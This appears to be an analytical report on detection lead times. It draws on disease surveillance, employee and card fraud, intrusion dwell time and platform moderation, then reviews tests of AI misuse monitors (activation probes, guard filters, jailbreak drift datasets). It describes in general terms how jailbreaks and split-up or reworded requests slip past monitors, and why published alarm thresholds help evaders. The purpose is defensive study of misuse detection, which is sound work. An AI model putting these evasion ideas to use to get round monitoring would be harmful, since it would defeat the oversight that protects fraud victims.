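Even the five-day figure depends on the quality of clinical testing. If the health department starts publishing results the day after each swab, the reports come out on day 12 and the lead time drops from five days to minus one, even though the sewage monitoring hasn't changed. Wastewater monitoring therefore shows the longest lead times where tests are scarce or slow. It may also be most useful there, but a lead time measured in such a place doesn't apply to a city with fast testing.

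Many published lead times come from comparing two complete curves rather than from alarms. Researchers shift one curve until it best matches the other, which they can do only after the wave has passed. They cannot learn from the shift when an alarm would have gone off or how many false alarms would have come before it. Scott Olesen, Maxim Imakaev and Claire Duvallet argued in 2021 that wastewater has no single lead time, because spotting a first case, estimating prevalence and noticing a sudden rise are different tasks.

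### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated influenza levels in the United States from Google searches. Its developers compared 50 million common search terms with past CDC data on doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that together matched best. The estimates were available after about a day, while the CDC's figures took one to two weeks.

This lead was only over the CDC's report. People mostly searched when they or their families were already ill, so the system was estimating current influenza levels (nowcasting) rather than predicting future ones. An early estimate is still useful if it is right, and at first the system's estimates agreed closely with the CDC's later figures.

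In spring 2009, Google Flu Trends badly underestimated the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic, which came outside the normal flu season. David Lazer and colleagues reported in 2014 that it later overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, at times by a factor of two. A simple projection from two-week-old CDC data was more accurate. Lazer's team suspected that Google's own changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, had altered what people typed. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

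A fast signal therefore needs regular checks against the slower one it is meant to precede. Google Flu Trends kept a lead of a week or more throughout, so measuring only the lead would not have revealed the problem. A misuse monitor that relies on how people phrase their requests could drift in the same way whenever the developer changes the product.

### What a week is worth

If cases double every week, an alarm raised seven days earlier comes when half as many people have been infected, and one raised fourteen days earlier comes when a quarter as many have.

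Researchers have built a model that uses this kind of growth to compare ways of detecting a new disease. It starts with one infected person and draws at random how many people each patient infects. Each new patient then has some chance of entering the detection system, for example by being ill enough to go to hospital. The alarm comes after a set number of such patients, plus a delay. The number of cases at the alarm is roughly

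- cases at alarm ≈ (patients needed ÷ share of infected people tested) × R^g

where R is the number of people each patient infects and g is the delay in generations of infection. Suppose the alarm needs five hospital patients, 5% of infected people go to hospital, R is 2.5, and it takes two generations for a patient to fall seriously ill and get a test result. The alarm then comes at about 100 × 2.5², or 625 cases. Testing twice as many infected people would halve that to about 310, but cutting the delay by one generation would reduce it to 250.

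The researchers checked the model against the dates of the first reported COVID-19 cases in the 50 US states, and its average error was just under a week. They then asked whether monitoring could have found the virus sooner in Wuhan, where doctors found it at about 3,400 cases. Routine testing of hospital patients would have found it at about 2,300 cases, only three days earlier. Wastewater monitoring would have found it later than doctors did, at about 4,600 cases. Sewage tests work only once a certain share of the population is infected, so they are slower in large catchments, and Wuhan's serve about 650,000 people each. The three-day estimate is less certain than it looks, because the check on US states involved testing travellers, not hospital patients or sewage.

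Gains were much larger for diseases that stay hidden. Hospital monitoring could have found HIV 110 weeks sooner, according to the model's estimate. COVID-19 soon filled hospitals with pneumonia patients, so monitoring could have saved little time.

Days are not always the best unit for measuring lead time. *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* simulated testing sewage from international flights. Later detection came with a much larger outbreak in the country of origin, but typically only a few dozen infected people had travelled abroad by the time of the alarm, regardless of how long detection took. An alarm that comes disastrously late for the country of origin may therefore still be early enough for other countries.

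Evidence from real outbreaks is harder to interpret. *Association between delayed outbreak identification and SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality* estimated that if every COVID-19 outbreak in Ontario's care homes in 2020 had been found early, there would have been 29% fewer cases and 31% fewer deaths. The researchers adjusted for differences between homes, but a home that notices an outbreak quickly may also be better at containing it.

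A review of 84 Ugandan outbreaks, *Association between timeliness of detection, notification and response and the magnitude, severity* (2025), linked slow detection to more cases, more deaths and longer outbreaks. The link with duration is partly arithmetic, since an outbreak that takes 60 days to find has to last at least 60 days. Slow notification, however, was linked to fewer cases and deaths, probably because officials report serious outbreaks faster. The review found no significant link between outcomes and the time to the first response. Response speed could still matter, because officials may also respond faster when an outbreak looks serious, which could hide the benefit.

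An alert that comes a week earlier can also be too late to change the outcome. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* concludes that with faster testing of samples from California, the global alerts about H1N1 in 2009 might have come about a week earlier, on 18 April. By then the virus had spread throughout Mexico and the United States, helped by Easter travel, so containment would still have been unlikely.

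### Alarms that are too uncertain to act on

Some biosecurity researchers doubt that earlier detection would help much, because the earliest signals are usually the least convincing. Unfamiliar genetic material found in sewage isn't linked to a patient, so nobody knows whether it makes people ill. Suppose sewage monitoring raises an alarm on day 10, officials need a week to confirm it, and hospitals would have noticed the outbreak on day 15. The sewage alarm has a lead time of five days but saves no time, because officials don't confirm it until day 17.

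Even a convincing alarm may not lead to quick action. Chinese scientists had identified a new coronavirus by 7 January 2020, but the authorities did not close off Wuhan until 23 January. If cases were doubling every five days or so, they grew about eightfold in those 16 days, far more than hospital monitoring would have saved. The National Academies' *Forecasting, Surveillance, and Early Warning* (2026) summarises a workshop at which the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out that pandemic plans often depend on a disease's severity, which may remain unknown for months.

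The usual reply is that governments can agree on the response beforehand. A weak signal might lead only to further testing, while a stronger one might lead hospitals to isolate patients. A sewage alarm also provides a genetic sequence, which laboratories can use to make a cheap test for finding infected people. Lipsitch suggests that quick decisions should carry an expiry date, which would make it easier to act on weak evidence because an overreaction would end by default.

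The Thai records offer some support for this reply. Thai law requires health workers to report 13 especially dangerous diseases within three hours and investigate them within 12. Watakulsin and colleagues found that 95% of outbreaks of these diseases met the notification target and 99% met the response target, but only 71% met the detection target. Agreed rules probably help, but these diseases also frighten people, and officials might have hurried even without the law.

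Responding quickly to an outbreak can matter as much as detecting it. The 7-1-7 Alliance cites modelling in which starting vaccination 15 days into an outbreak, instead of at the current average time, would prevent about 80% of cholera cases but only about 35% of meningitis cases.

### How far misuse resembles an epidemic

Misuse can spread like a disease when people copy it. If fraudsters share a working prompt for forging summonses and the number of people using it doubles every week, finding it a week sooner halves the number of victims before detection. But misuse by a single gang may never grow. If the gang defrauds 10 people a week, finding it after nine weeks instead of ten spares 10 of 100 victims. A developer therefore has to know whether misuse is growing before it can estimate how many victims an extra week of lead time would spare.

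Late reporting is a problem for both disease outbreaks and AI misuse. In the 7-1-7 Alliance's five-country analysis, the most widespread obstacle was patients delaying care. Victims of fraud may also wait to report it, or not realise what has happened. Uganda's private clinics also have a parallel in AI misuse, because a gang that uses several companies' chatbots leaves each company with only part of the evidence.

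AI developers can record each conversation as it happens, which avoids most of the delay that disease monitoring has between a patient's visit to the pharmacy and the arrival of the data. They can also close an account within minutes, whereas a vaccination campaign takes days or weeks to organise. But they have no laboratory test to confirm that a suspicious cluster is harmful, and no known incubation period to help them work out when it began.

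Viruses evolve, but they can't use a health department's published alarm threshold to avoid detection, so publishing it has no effect on the next influenza season. If an AI company published its threshold, fraudsters would know how many forged summonses they could request each day without setting off an alarm.

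## Records from fraud, computer security and online platforms

Fraudsters, hackers and propagandists change their methods when they start getting caught, so records of their activity are a closer match for AI misuse than records of disease. All three fields publish timing figures. Some improve when detection gets faster, but others improve because attackers get faster or users stop complaining.

### Employee fraud

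*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 frauds by people against their own employers, which ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The frauds ran for a median of 12 months before detection and cost a median of $104,000. The median duration was 18 months in the 2016 edition, fell to 12 by 2022, and has stayed there since.

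| Duration before detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

The table compares different frauds, so it doesn't show how much a company would save by catching a particular fraud sooner. Senior people tend to commit the longer frauds, and they also steal faster. Frauds by owners and executives had a median duration of 23 months and a median loss of $475,000, or about $20,700 a month. Those by ordinary employees had medians of 8 months and $50,000, or about $6,300 a month. Catching an ordinary employee after 6 months instead of 12 would therefore save roughly $38,000, not the $60,000 that the first two rows suggest.

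Comparisons between detection methods have a similar flaw. Tips led to 43% of the discoveries, after a median of 12 months. Automated transaction monitoring led to only 3%, after a median of 7 months, while frauds discovered through the police had run for a median of 24 months. ACFE suggests that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. But the police can only discover frauds that the company's own controls have missed, and those may be the best hidden, so a company that installs monitoring can't be expected to find the same frauds in a quarter of the time.

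Onset in these records is the earliest dishonest act that the examiner can trace. The 12 months run from onset to discovery, so they are a detection delay, and the records have no separate reference event from which to calculate a lead time. Right truncation, the absence of cases that have begun but not yet come to light, matters less here than it would for a new AI product. Employee fraud has existed for much longer than a typical scheme lasts, and ACFE selects cases by when they were investigated, so frauds that began many years ago can still enter the data. Frauds that nobody ever finds are a bigger gap. ACFE accepts that the true extent of fraud "may never be fully measurable", and its figure that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud is an estimate by its members.

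### Card fraud and late labels

Card fraud has a much more precise onset, because every payment has a timestamp. Payment companies typically check each payment twice. First, a fast system approves or blocks it within about a tenth of a second. Slower models then examine completed payments, and human investigators review their alerts and block the card if they confirm fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured the time from the first fraudulent payment to the blocking of the card on a real system. Investigators blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within seven to ten days.

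Cardholders sometimes dispute a fraudulent charge weeks later, and the bank then reverses the payment, which is called a *chargeback*. If no investigator has checked the payment, the chargeback may be the first sign of fraud. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, which limits the delay. But until the deadline passes, an undisputed fraud looks the same in the records as a genuine payment.

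This delay can put wrong labels in the data the company uses to retrain its model. Suppose a new scam produces 100 fraudulent payments a day, and the delay before a chargeback is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days. By day 10 there have been 1,000 fraudulent payments, but only about 150 have been disputed. If the company retrains its model that day and treats every undisputed payment as genuine, it trains the model to classify the other 850 as normal. Even on day 30, only about 1,100 of the 3,000 fraudulent payments would be labeled correctly.

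The company could instead train only on payments at least 90 days old, since about 95% of the frauds among them will have the right label. But then the training data would contain no example of the new scam until day 90.

Investigators supply labels much sooner, but they have time to check only a few alerts. The existing model chooses those alerts, so they mostly resemble scams it already detects. One response is to train two models, one on the investigators' labels and the other on the slower reports from customers. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes a similar strategy that uses both kinds of label. Another response is to estimate how long each label is likely to take to arrive, using the same survival methods that correct detection delays for truncation.

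Late labels also make it harder to notice that a model has stopped working. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) reports that researchers in card fraud mostly notice a change in fraudsters' behaviour when the model's error rate rises, and nobody can calculate that rate without labels. Until the labels arrive, a change is visible only if the payments themselves look different, so a scam that imitates ordinary shopping goes unnoticed.

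*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes two ways that delayed labels affect measured accuracy. If the delay is unrelated to the model's decision and to whether the payment was fraudulent, the measured accuracy is only out of date. If the model's decisions determine which labels arrive, the measurement is biased. For example, a bank that declines a payment gets no chargeback, so it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. One remedy is to investigate a random sample of cases, regardless of the model's decisions.

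An AI company that blocks a request has the same problem as a bank that declines a payment, but the AI company also has no equivalent of the chargeback. For example, someone who pays a false fine after receiving a forged summons will complain to the bank or the police, and probably won't know that the fraudsters used a chatbot.

Nguyen and colleagues used the payments made while an alert waits for an investigator to help decide whether the suspicious payment was fraud. More than 90% of cards have at least one further payment within a day of the first fraud. A first payment in a foreign country looks suspicious, for instance, but several more in the same area suggest a holiday. On more than 30 million payments, a model that used payments from both before and after the suspicious one detected fraud better than a similar model that used only the earlier ones. Waiting for the later payments adds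 little delay when alerts are already queued, but in a system that could block the card immediately, the thief would keep spending during the wait.

They also scored the models on whether the models flagged the first fraudulent payment on each card. An ordinary score per payment ignores timing, as did Fawcett and Provost's scores per account-day. In these records, the natural reference event is the cardholder's complaint. The missing cases are frauds that cardholders never notice and declined payments that nobody investigates.

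### Dwell time

In computer security, detection delay is called *dwell time*, the time from the start of an intrusion to its discovery. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the global median dwell time was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The median was about nine days when organisations discovered the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Organisations were the first to find evidence in 52% of cases and outsiders in 34%, while the attackers announced themselves in the other 14%.

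These numbers are far lower than they used to be. The median was 416 days in 2011, 56 in 2019 and 24 in 2020, according to Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* (2021). Part of the fall comes from better detection and part from *ransomware*, which criminals use to encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. The criminals have to reveal themselves to get paid, so these intrusions end quickly even if the victim has no monitoring.

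Ransomware's share of Mandiant's investigations rose from 14% in 2019 to 25% in 2020, while the overall median dwell time fell by 32 days to 24. In 2020 the median was 5 days for ransomware and 45 days for everything else. From these figures we can roughly estimate how much of the fall came from the change in the mix. If dwell times for the other intrusions follow an exponential distribution with a median of 45 days, and nearly all ransomware surfaces within about three weeks, the overall median should be about 26 days, close to the actual 24. With ransomware at its 2019 share, the same calculation gives about 35 days. The growth of ransomware therefore accounts for roughly nine of the 32 days. Mandiant credited both causes, according to Security MEA's *FireEye releases the FireEye Mandiant M-Trends 2021 report* (2021).

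Ransomware also distorted the split between internal and external discovery. Mandiant used to count a ransom note as notification by an outsider, as SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* points out. This helped reduce the median dwell time for externally discovered intrusions from 73 days to 28 in one year, even though ransom notes don't show how well outsiders detect intrusions. Mandiant now reports these notes separately. For 2024, *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives median dwell times of 5 days when attackers announced themselves, 26 days when other outsiders reported the intrusion, and 10 days for internal discovery.

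The median dwell time recently rose to 14 days, which Mandiant attributes mainly to espionage and to North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Both kinds of intrusion had a median dwell time of 122 days, so the rise does not show that detection has got worse. A low median can also hide some very long intrusions. In 2021, when the median was 21 days, 8% of investigations found intruders who had been present for more than a year and a half.

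The figures also depend on who hires the investigators. Sophos, another security company, found a median of only three days in 661 cases, most of them from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. In Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), the median was two days for customers whose networks the company was already monitoring and five days for those that called in its incident response team. Monitored customers made up 69% of the cases, which lowers the overall median.

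Investigators often can't be sure when an intrusion began because the logs from that time no longer exist. In cases that involved BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access, the intruders went undetected for 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. Investigators can't tell from such logs how the intruders got in. Sophos found firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, and in some cases for only 24 hours.

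### Detection before damage

Dwell time can be short because the defender detected the intrusion quickly or because the attacker acted quickly. A ransomware victim who discovers an intrusion on day 5, when the screens lock, has a shorter dwell time than an organization that finds a spy on day 14, but has no lead time before the damage. In Sophos's cases, attackers typically stole data about 79 hours after the attack began, and the victim detected the attack 1.9 hours after the theft. Measured against the theft, the lead time was about minus two hours, so a median dwell time of three days can still mean that detection came too late to prevent the theft.

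Attackers can also shorten the lead time without becoming harder to detect. Some groups specialise in breaking into networks and then pass the access to others, who do the serious damage. The median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An alarm one hour after the break-in would have come about seven hours before the typical hand-off in 2022, but almost an hour after it in 2025. However, Help Net Security reports that only 9% of the 2025 investigations involved this division of labour. The second group may also still need time to do its damage after the hand-off.

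An intrusion can also continue after it is discovered, so IBM's annual survey measures *time to identify* a breach separately from *time to contain* it. The 2026 averages were 183 days and 64 days, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), so containment took about a quarter of the total. In the forged-summons example, the time to identify is 12 days, because the alarm came on day 12, and the time to contain is 6 days, because the bans came on day 18. Saving a day on either adds a day of usable lead time, but only faster identification shortens dwell time.

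IBM's 183 days and Mandiant's 14 days are both meant to measure time to discovery. IBM reports a mean, which a few very long intrusions can raise a great deal, while Mandiant reports a median. The companies also draw on different victims, so neither figure is a benchmark for the other.

Breaches that lasted less than 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, while longer ones cost $5.65 million. SecureWorld argues that speed explains nearly all of this difference. That claim is too strong, because bigger and more complicated breaches also take longer to contain.

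The reference event in security is usually a ransom note, a theft of data or a warning from outside. Few published medians come with the share of intrusions discovered before that event. The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered and those that victims handled themselves.

### What platforms count

Online platforms remove millions of harmful posts and publish statistics about them every few months. Facebook reports *prevalence*, the share of all content views that were of posts or other content that broke its rules. YouTube calls its version the *violative view rate*. Both companies calculate the share by having reviewers check the content seen in a random sample of views. YouTube estimated its rate at 16 to 18 views in every 10,000 for the last quarter of 2020.

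The *proactive rate* is the share of the removed content that the platform found before any user reported it. In the terms used for lead time, it is the share of detected cases in which the alarm came before the first user report. It does not record how long before, or how long the post had been up. It also leaves out every post that the platform never removed. Here are two invented platforms, each with a billion views and 10,000 harmful posts:

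| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts removed | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Found before a user report | 8,910 | 990 |
| Proactive rate | 99% | 99% |
| Typical time online before removal | 10 minutes | 20 days |
| Average views of each removed post | 5 | 900 |
| Average views of each remaining post | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prevalence | 0.10% | 0.99% |

Both platforms can advertise a proactive rate of 99%, although B leaves nine tenths of the harmful posts online and removes the rest only after most people have seen them. B's rate would rise if users reported fewer posts. If five of the ten user reports never came and those posts stayed up, the rate would be 99.5%.

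Facebook's figures show how far these measures can diverge. For the third quarter of 2020, it reported a proactive rate of about 95% for hate speech. Internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 included an estimate that the company might be acting on as little as 3–5% of hate speech. Facebook replied that prevalence was the better measure and was falling. This is a reasonable defence of prevalence, but not of the proactive rate.

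Prevalence reflects both missed posts and slow removal, because each adds views, but it works badly for new harms. If a new scam accounts for one view in a million, a random sample of 10,000 views has about a 1% chance of including it. Even if a reviewer sees the scam, they may label it harmless because no rule covers it yet. Prevalence is better suited to checking whether a platform is controlling a known problem. An AI developer could calculate a similar measure by reviewing a random sample of conversations, but it would have the same limitation.

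### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. The company published an unusually detailed timeline over the following days:

| Event | Minutes after the broadcast began |
|---|---|
| Broadcast ends | 17 |
| First user report | 29 |

The video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast, and neither the viewers nor Facebook's software flagged it. The company said that a classifier needs many training examples and that videos of this kind are rare. It removed the video within minutes of a call from the New Zealand police, when the video had about 4,000 views. Before Facebook knew of the video, someone had posted a link on the forum 8chan to a copy on a file-sharing site.

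The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended, so the lead time over the end of the broadcast was −12 minutes. The first copy had already appeared elsewhere by then, so the lead time over that event was also negative, which mattered more for the video's later spread. In the next 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video. Its software blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload, so up to 300,000 appeared on the site before Facebook removed them.

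Once Facebook had the original, it was looking for copies of a known video, which is much easier than recognising a new one. Users edited some copies to evade the matching software, and Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. If the software had still caught every copy, a proactive rate for the whole event would have rounded to 100%, because the original was only one of 1.5 million videos. The 4,000 views would not have noticeably changed Facebook's quarterly prevalence either. Both measures average over so much content that the one late detection barely affects them, even though its consequences were serious.

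### What European data show about time to action

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a *statement of reasons* when they restrict a post or an account. Online platforms also submit these statements to a public database, which opened in September 2023. The entries include the dates of the post and the decision, so outsiders can calculate how long content stayed up before the platform acted.

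*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that TikTok made 89% of its decisions on the day the content appeared. X reported doing so for every decision, which the researchers considered odd. That would mean X never acted on a post from an earlier day, so the figure seems more likely to be a reporting error. Studies cited in *Record Sufficiency* (2026) found that platforms differ greatly in what they submit, so a ranking by delay may partly reflect differences in reporting.

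*Automated Transparency* (2024) reports an average delay of 3.9 days for content that users posted after the database opened, and 457.9 days for older content. A gap this large could appear even if platforms had not become faster. The paper appeared less than seven months after the database opened, so right truncation lowers the average for newer content. Older posts could enter the database only if they were still online when it opened, so the average for older content excludes all the posts that platforms had removed quickly.

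Suppose a platform removes 100 harmful posts a day, 90 within hours of posting and 10 after exactly 500 days. In the first 60 days of the database, it submits 5,400 statements about new posts, with an average delay of about zero, and 600 about old posts, with an average delay of 500 days. The true average delay is 50 days, far from the average for either group.

However, the average over all 6,000 decisions is 50 days. Grouping cases by the date of the decision instead of the date of posting removes the bias if the volume of harmful posts and the speed of removal have been steady for long enough. An AI company could use the same approach for misuse cases only if its product had been in steady use for longer than its longest delays.

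Even a correct average would hide differences shorter than a day, because the two studies measure time in days. A video that stayed up for 29 minutes counts the same as one the platform removed after one minute. The studies also measure from posting to decision, which combines the time to notice a post with the time to decide about it. Posts that a platform never acted on have no statement, so the average excludes them. Both studies cover only the database's first months, so they are a better guide to reading such data than to how fast platforms act today.

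### Influence networks that ran for years

A platform can remove individual posts within a day but take years to discover who is behind them. In a coordinated influence network, a group uses many fake accounts to pose as independent people. Platforms announce when they remove such a network, usually describing its size and audience but not giving a clear start date. Researchers have reconstructed the start dates of some of the larger networks.

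The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, bought its first known Facebook advertisements about American politics in June 2015. In September 2017, after a delay of 27 months, Facebook announced that it had closed about 470 of the agency's accounts and pages. The announcement came ten months after the US presidential election, a lead time of about −10 months. The *New York Times Magazine* had described the agency's hoaxes against Americans in June 2015, so the lead time over the first public report was worse than −2 years.

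In September 2020, two months before the next presidential election, Facebook announced that it had removed a much smaller network linked to the same agency, with 13 accounts and two pages. The network was still building an audience. The improvement reflects cooperation with outside investigators as much as better monitoring, because the investigation began with a tip from the FBI.

Another Russian operation, known as Secondary Infektion, began in 2014. Outside researchers started to uncover most of it only after Facebook removed a small number of its accounts in May 2019. The research company Graphika later traced more than 2,500 items on over 300 websites. The operators typically abandoned an account after a single post, so a platform measuring account lifespans would have found many of less than a day, even though the operation ran for more than five years before anyone exposed it. Misusers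 of AI could also keep account lifespans short during a long operation by opening a new chatbot account for every forged document.

Dating an operation's onset from its accounts can also make the operation look older than it is. In 2022 Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory analysed pro-Western accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. The tweets went back to March 2012, but some of them came from an overt US government programme. The covert campaigns had run for almost five years.

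These cases show that delays of two to five years are possible on platforms with large security teams. They don't provide an average lifespan, because researchers write more about large, long-running operations than about networks that a platform closed in their first week, and nobody can count the networks that are still running.

### Onsets, reference events and missing cases

| Record | Onset | Usual reference event | Missing cases |
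|---|---|---|---|
| Employee fraud | Earliest dishonest act that the examiner can trace | None; the loss at discovery serves instead | Frauds that nobody finds or investigates |
| Card fraud | First fraudulent payment on the card | Cardholder's complaint | Frauds that cardholders overlook; declined payments |
| Network intrusions | Earliest break-in that the surviving logs show | Ransom note, data theft or outside warning | Undiscovered intrusions; victims who hire no investigator |
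| Harmful posts | Time of posting | First user report | Posts that the platform never acts on |
| Influence networks | Earliest known post, account or advertisement | Election or first public report | Networks that are still running or that no platform has announced |

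## Tests of AI misuse detectors and of methods that search usage logs

Most published tests of AI misuse detectors measure static accuracy on known kinds of misuse, and some also measure how early in a conversation a detector raises its first flag. A few come closer to measuring how soon a developer would notice a new pattern across many conversations.

### High scores on known misuse

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection AI presented the Iris Cyber Probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe is a small classifier that takes as input a larger model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe can score every token with little extra compute, whereas a text monitor needs a second language model to reread the conversation.

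The researchers divided sessions with AI agents into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. They compared the probe with several text monitors, including one based on the language model Kimi K3. At the "5% setting" below, each detector flags at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set.

| Measure | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
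| Harmful chunks detected, 1% setting | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged, 5% setting | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions detected, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |

The probe is much better at locating harm within a session, but only slightly better at identifying which sessions contain harm. It would therefore help a developer that wants to interrupt misuse as it happens more than one that only wants a list of accounts to investigate. The probe also flags more harmless chunks, which explains some of the gap in the first row, but it still did better when the researchers compared the two over a range of false positive rates.

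The researchers drew the training and test sessions from the same sources and labelled them under the same cybersecurity policy, so the 93.1% describes performance on familiar kinds of misuse. Even among these sources, the probe at the 1% setting detected 92% of harmful sessions in synthetic data but only 73% in data from deployment.

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested five specialised filters on a benchmark called BELLS. Some of its requests are plainly harmful, and others hide the harm behind a *jailbreak*, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions. The researchers also gave the requests to general-purpose language models and simply asked whether each one was harmful. These are some of the detection rates for plain requests:

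| System | Fraud and deception | Malware and hacking | Weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| LangKit | 27% | 53% | 20% |
| Lakera Guard | 83% | 90% | 63% |
| NeMo | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 100% | 100% |

NeMo, the best of the specialised filters, relies on a general model, GPT-3.5. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that the weaker filters recognise the surface features of known jailbreaks, which a direct question about making a bomb lacks. This is partly by design, since Prompt Guard was trained on jailbreaks. But a company that relied only on such a filter would miss any new scam in which the scammers asked directly for what they wanted.

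General models are more likely to catch new misuse because they can recognise harm without having seen that kind of request before. But they still miss some requests that a policy forbids. The six general models caught only 3–30% of the requests in BELLS's "expert advice" category, and they could similarly miss a forged summons that reads like ordinary legal drafting. The six models are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher.

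### Speed within one conversation

A monitor can detect a harmful session and still be late. In the 2,828 harmful sessions of the Iris test set, the probe's first alert at the 5% setting came during the first harmful chunk in 56% of sessions, before it in 10% and after it in 28%. The other 6% had no alert. Some of the early alerts may have been correct, because the researchers inspected flagged chunks labeled "harmless" and thought many looked harmful.

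*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* found that monitors often flag misuse too early rather than too late. It accepts a first flag only between the first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. In its hardest cases, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. With thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations, most monitors flagged 78–96% of the harmful ones, but the first flag fell inside the permitted window in only 14–50% of them. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average for one of the monitoring models.

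The researchers penalise a monitor for flagging early because an early flag interrupts people who may never do anything harmful. They also tested conversations in which the AI agent refused at the first harmful step, and most of the better monitors still flagged 28–48% of these. This is a serious problem if each flag blocks a user. It matters less if the flag only adds the conversation to a list for later review, and a refused request can still be useful evidence that somebody is trying a new scam.

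How early in a conversation a monitor flags misuse is a poor predictor of how soon anyone will notice a new pattern. Suppose fraudsters hold 50 conversations a day to obtain forged summonses. Monitor A flags 1 in 100 of these conversations, always at the first message, while monitor B flags half of them, but only after the fraudster has received the document. B flags about 25 conversations on the first day, and A flags about one every two days. B gives investigators a much better chance of noticing the campaign in its first week, even though its flags come too late to stop those documents.

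### Harms and dates the detector has not seen

Researchers can imitate new misuse by leaving a category out of a detector's training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four randomly chosen topics from the training data of a small prompt filter. The filter did about as well on three of them as one trained on all the topics, but its accuracy fell to 62.2% on the fourth, copyright violations.

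This is encouraging, but all four topics came from the same dataset as the rest, so the unseen requests may have resembled the familiar ones more than truly new requests would. DUDE's designers had this problem when a version that did better on known diseases hidden from it failed on a real new one.

A filter that generalises well also doesn't reveal that a new pattern exists. It might label every forged summons "unsafe" from the first day, but the developer would see only slightly more unsafe requests than usual. The filter would protect people until the fraudsters changed their wording, and nobody would be looking for the next version.

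Another approach is to train a detector on early data and test it on later data. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks initially and 5.5% nine months later.

That average could mean that the detector misses a few uses of every jailbreak, or that it misses every use of one new jailbreak that makes up 5.5% of attempts. Only the second case matters for detection delay, and an average miss rate can't distinguish it from the first.

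Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on that week's new requests, treating its own labels as correct. With 0.1% of harmless requests flagged, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as retraining on human labels. The method worked because the jailbreaks in the dataset changed gradually, so the current detector could usually recognise the next week's variants. If a completely new kind appeared, the detector would label it harmless and then be trained on that wrong label. Banks create the same problem when they treat fraudulent payments as genuine because no customer disputed them.

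For such cases they built a second monitor that tests what a suspicious prompt does. It takes a prompt that has produced a harmful answer, removes the harmful question and inserts ten others, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. While flagging 1% of harmless requests, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks in the dataset, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector. But it caught some new kinds of attack that the retrained detector missed. The second monitor would not help with forged summonses if the fraudsters could get them without a jailbreak.

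The dataset has dates, but it doesn't cover the start of most jailbreaks. About three quarters of the examples come from a website where users voted on jailbreaks. The researchers simulated daily use from the votes and treated the day a jailbreak had the most net votes as its first day. The test therefore begins once a jailbreak is popular, so it can't show whether a monitor would have found it while only a few people were using it.

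### Misuse spread over many accounts

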